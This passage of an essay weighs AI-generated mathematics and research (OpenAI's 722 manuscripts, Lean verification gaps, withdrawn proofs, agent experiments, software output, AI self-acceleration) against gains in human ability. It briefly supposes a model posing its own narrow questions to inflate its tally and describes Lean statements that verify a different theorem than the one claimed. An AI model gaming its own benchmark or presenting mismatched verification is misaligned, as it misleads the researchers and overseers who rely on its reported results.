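The number of results also depends on how many problems a company tries and which results it publishes. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to release the problems its model failed to solve. Some of the questions were so specific that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed them itself. A system that can choose its own questions could produce many new theorems that interest few people.

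Counting manuscripts instead of problems would exaggerate the output further. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists one group of nine related manuscripts, some of which depend on others in the group.

### How far the proofs have been checked

About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites Retraction Watch, a company representative said that about half of the results were released without full verification.

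OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total, but this counts only errors found by then. Sutherland expected most of the proofs to be right or fixable, and some to contain errors that might be serious.

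Later checks roughly support that view. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checker, OSVerify, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision. The eleven are not a random sample of the 722, so they don't give an error rate for the whole collection.

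Even when a computer has checked a Lean proof, the formal statement it proves may differ from the theorem in the paper. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI manuscript about a two-dimensional geometric object. The Lean version omits the requirement that the object be two-dimensional, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges, so the computer verified a different theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports a similar mismatch in OpenAI's most famous claim, its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem.

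Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas in the solution. OpenAI denied this. If they are right, the result would be weaker evidence of what the model could do alone.

In late October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. Five outside physicists convened by the company accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, which OpenAI had not released. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that the proof, even if correct, establishes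 only a weak kind of existence that the official prize statement excludes.

An even larger claim is too recent to count as evidence. In November, Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), an account of a Financial Times article, describes the proof as both alleged and verified.

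Some of the 722 manuscripts are probably wrong or unimportant, but the Lean proofs alone cover about 156 problems. Even if only half of those problems were worth solving and stated faithfully in Lean, one model would have solved nearly 80 worthwhile problems, which is a remarkable amount of mathematics by earlier standards.

### Proofs that nobody understands

A correct theorem contributes less to later research if other mathematicians can't learn from its proof. One number theorist told the Financial Times that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had removed technical obstacles from his own work, but he wasn't sure anyone understood the proof. He could use the theorem without understanding how it was proved, but any new technique in the proof would be harder for him to reuse.

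Opinions of the writing vary. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared the structure of the formal proofs in 96 OpenAI projects with that of proofs in mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs. A good intermediate result usually makes a proof shorter, because the mathematician proves it once and uses it several times. In 40% of OpenAI's proofs, the intermediate claims made the proof longer, compared with 13% in mathlib. OpenAI's proofs also achieved 31% of the shortening that was possible through reuse, compared with 73% in mathlib. Part of that gap comes from automated proof tools. Among proofs that used none, the figures were 55% and 86%.

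Mathlib is a demanding comparison because it is a shared library that people have tidied for reuse. A human mathematician's first draft might look much worse. Aryal also found that, with automation set aside, OpenAI's proofs were no more compressible than mathlib's.

Checking and explaining these results takes far longer than producing them. At three hours each, the 372 results took about 1,100 hours of computing, which probably doesn't include failed attempts. If a referee needed 20 hours per manuscript, reading all 722 would take more than 14,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

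Some valuable results in AI-generated proofs may go unnoticed until people who know the field examine them. In December 2026, New Scientist reported that outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, had found that a published OpenAI proof contained a more important result than the one the model had been asked for. The result concerned the complexity of Boolean circuits, according to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*.

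### Whole projects and software

Open problems in mathematics come with a precise question and a clear standard for success, but most research has neither. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested more of what a scientist does by giving AI agents research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

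Two projects are a small sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge other approaches to it harshly. But the outcome fits Shockley's hurdle model. An agent with a 95% chance of clearing each of six of the hurdles, but only a 20% chance of choosing a worthwhile experiment and a 20% chance of interpreting the result correctly, would complete good research about 3% of the time. Raising the six stronger skills to 100% would increase that only to 4%.

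Software offers larger samples. In 2026 the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools had raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads showed no corresponding increase. The 30% is what we would expect if writing code made up about 36% of the work behind a release and AI made that part 2.8 times as fast:

1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3

The remaining work would include design, testing and agreeing on what to build. Another possible explanation is that developers used the tools for small changes that didn't justify a new release.

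Counting lines of code would suggest that AI had nearly tripled software output, while counting releases would suggest an increase of about a third, and counting downloads might show no increase. Counts of papers may mislead in the same way as AI makes papers easier to write. However, flat downloads don't prove that the software got no better, because total downloads depend on how much time users have, just as the number of prizes depends on how many a committee awards.

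### The speed of AI research

AI companies use their own systems to develop new ones. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September the company reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the speed of AI development that it could attribute to AI. Both claims are self-reported, but the second is more informative because it concerns the speed of progress rather than the amount of code written. It doesn't rule out a smaller lasting speed-up, such as 50%, which would still be very valuable.

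Epoch's index, an outside check, has also risen steadily, with no sign of a recent jump. But the index can't show how much of that rise is due to AI. If improvements were becoming harder to find, AI assistance might be what kept progress from slowing, just as rising human ability could have contributed unnoticed to the growth of 20th-century science.

Much of the theory of how AI might accelerate its own development concerns the number of AI workers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that many recent models use

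AI labour = computing power × efficiency

If a new technique lets the same computers run twice as many copies of an AI system, AI labour doubles, although no copy is more intelligent. A forecast of explosive growth in AI labour from such techniques could therefore be correct even if greater intelligence added nothing to research.

The same paper shows that growth in capability also depends heavily on how long each generation takes to build. If every new system were twice as capable as the last and took six months to build, capability would be 1,024 times as high after five years, but it would never become infinite. If the first took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of generations would fit into a single year. Experiments, training and chip manufacturing all take time, so the halving would eventually have to stop.

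With embryo selection, by contrast, each generation would take more than two decades.

### From models to people

Probably the most important difference between AI systems and people is that AI systems can be copied. Once a model can solve a certain kind of problem, its owner can run thousands of copies on thousands of problems. This resembles the entry effect more than the output effect, because many capable workers arrive at once. A drug that made one mathematician equally able would produce only one such worker. We therefore can't infer from the October release how much more an individual can do as her ability rises.

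The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten people of Balaban's ability would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If so, the problem needed more such people rather than a mind beyond the human range. Witten thinks that a solution to the other half of the prize problem, which has no such groundwork, is still far off.

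Copies of an AI system also tend to miss the same errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro had repaired after an earlier error. Three more reviews by OpenAI's systems found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof. If each reviewer had an independent 50% chance of noticing such an error, all three would miss it one time in eight. If all three always missed the same errors, the second and third reviews would add nothing. Human referees with different training probably overlap less in the errors they miss.

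Speed also makes the comparison harder. OpenAI says its model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in about 88 hours. A human team that took five years might have understood the problem just as well, so solving it quickly isn't by itself evidence of deeper thought. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports the company's statement that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. That would suggest ability, not just brute force, but Sutherland says people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model.

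The skills of AI systems are also more uneven than people's. A person who could settle hundreds of open problems could almost certainly explain the solutions to a colleague and say which ones mattered, because these abilities tend to go together in people. A model's abilities can be less even because developers can train it heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, and proofs are easier to mark than explanations or research judgement. Raising human g, if it were possible, might improve these abilities more evenly and therefore help more with whole projects.

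Mathematics needs no laboratory, so better thinking produces results there with the fewest delays. It also suits AI systems unusually well, so their record in mathematics may overstate how much an equal gain in ability would help a human mathematician, who can't be copied. Their record in the laboratory sciences may understate how much such a gain would help a human chemist, because she would also have the equipment, practical skills and sense of when a measurement looks wrong that most AI systems lack.
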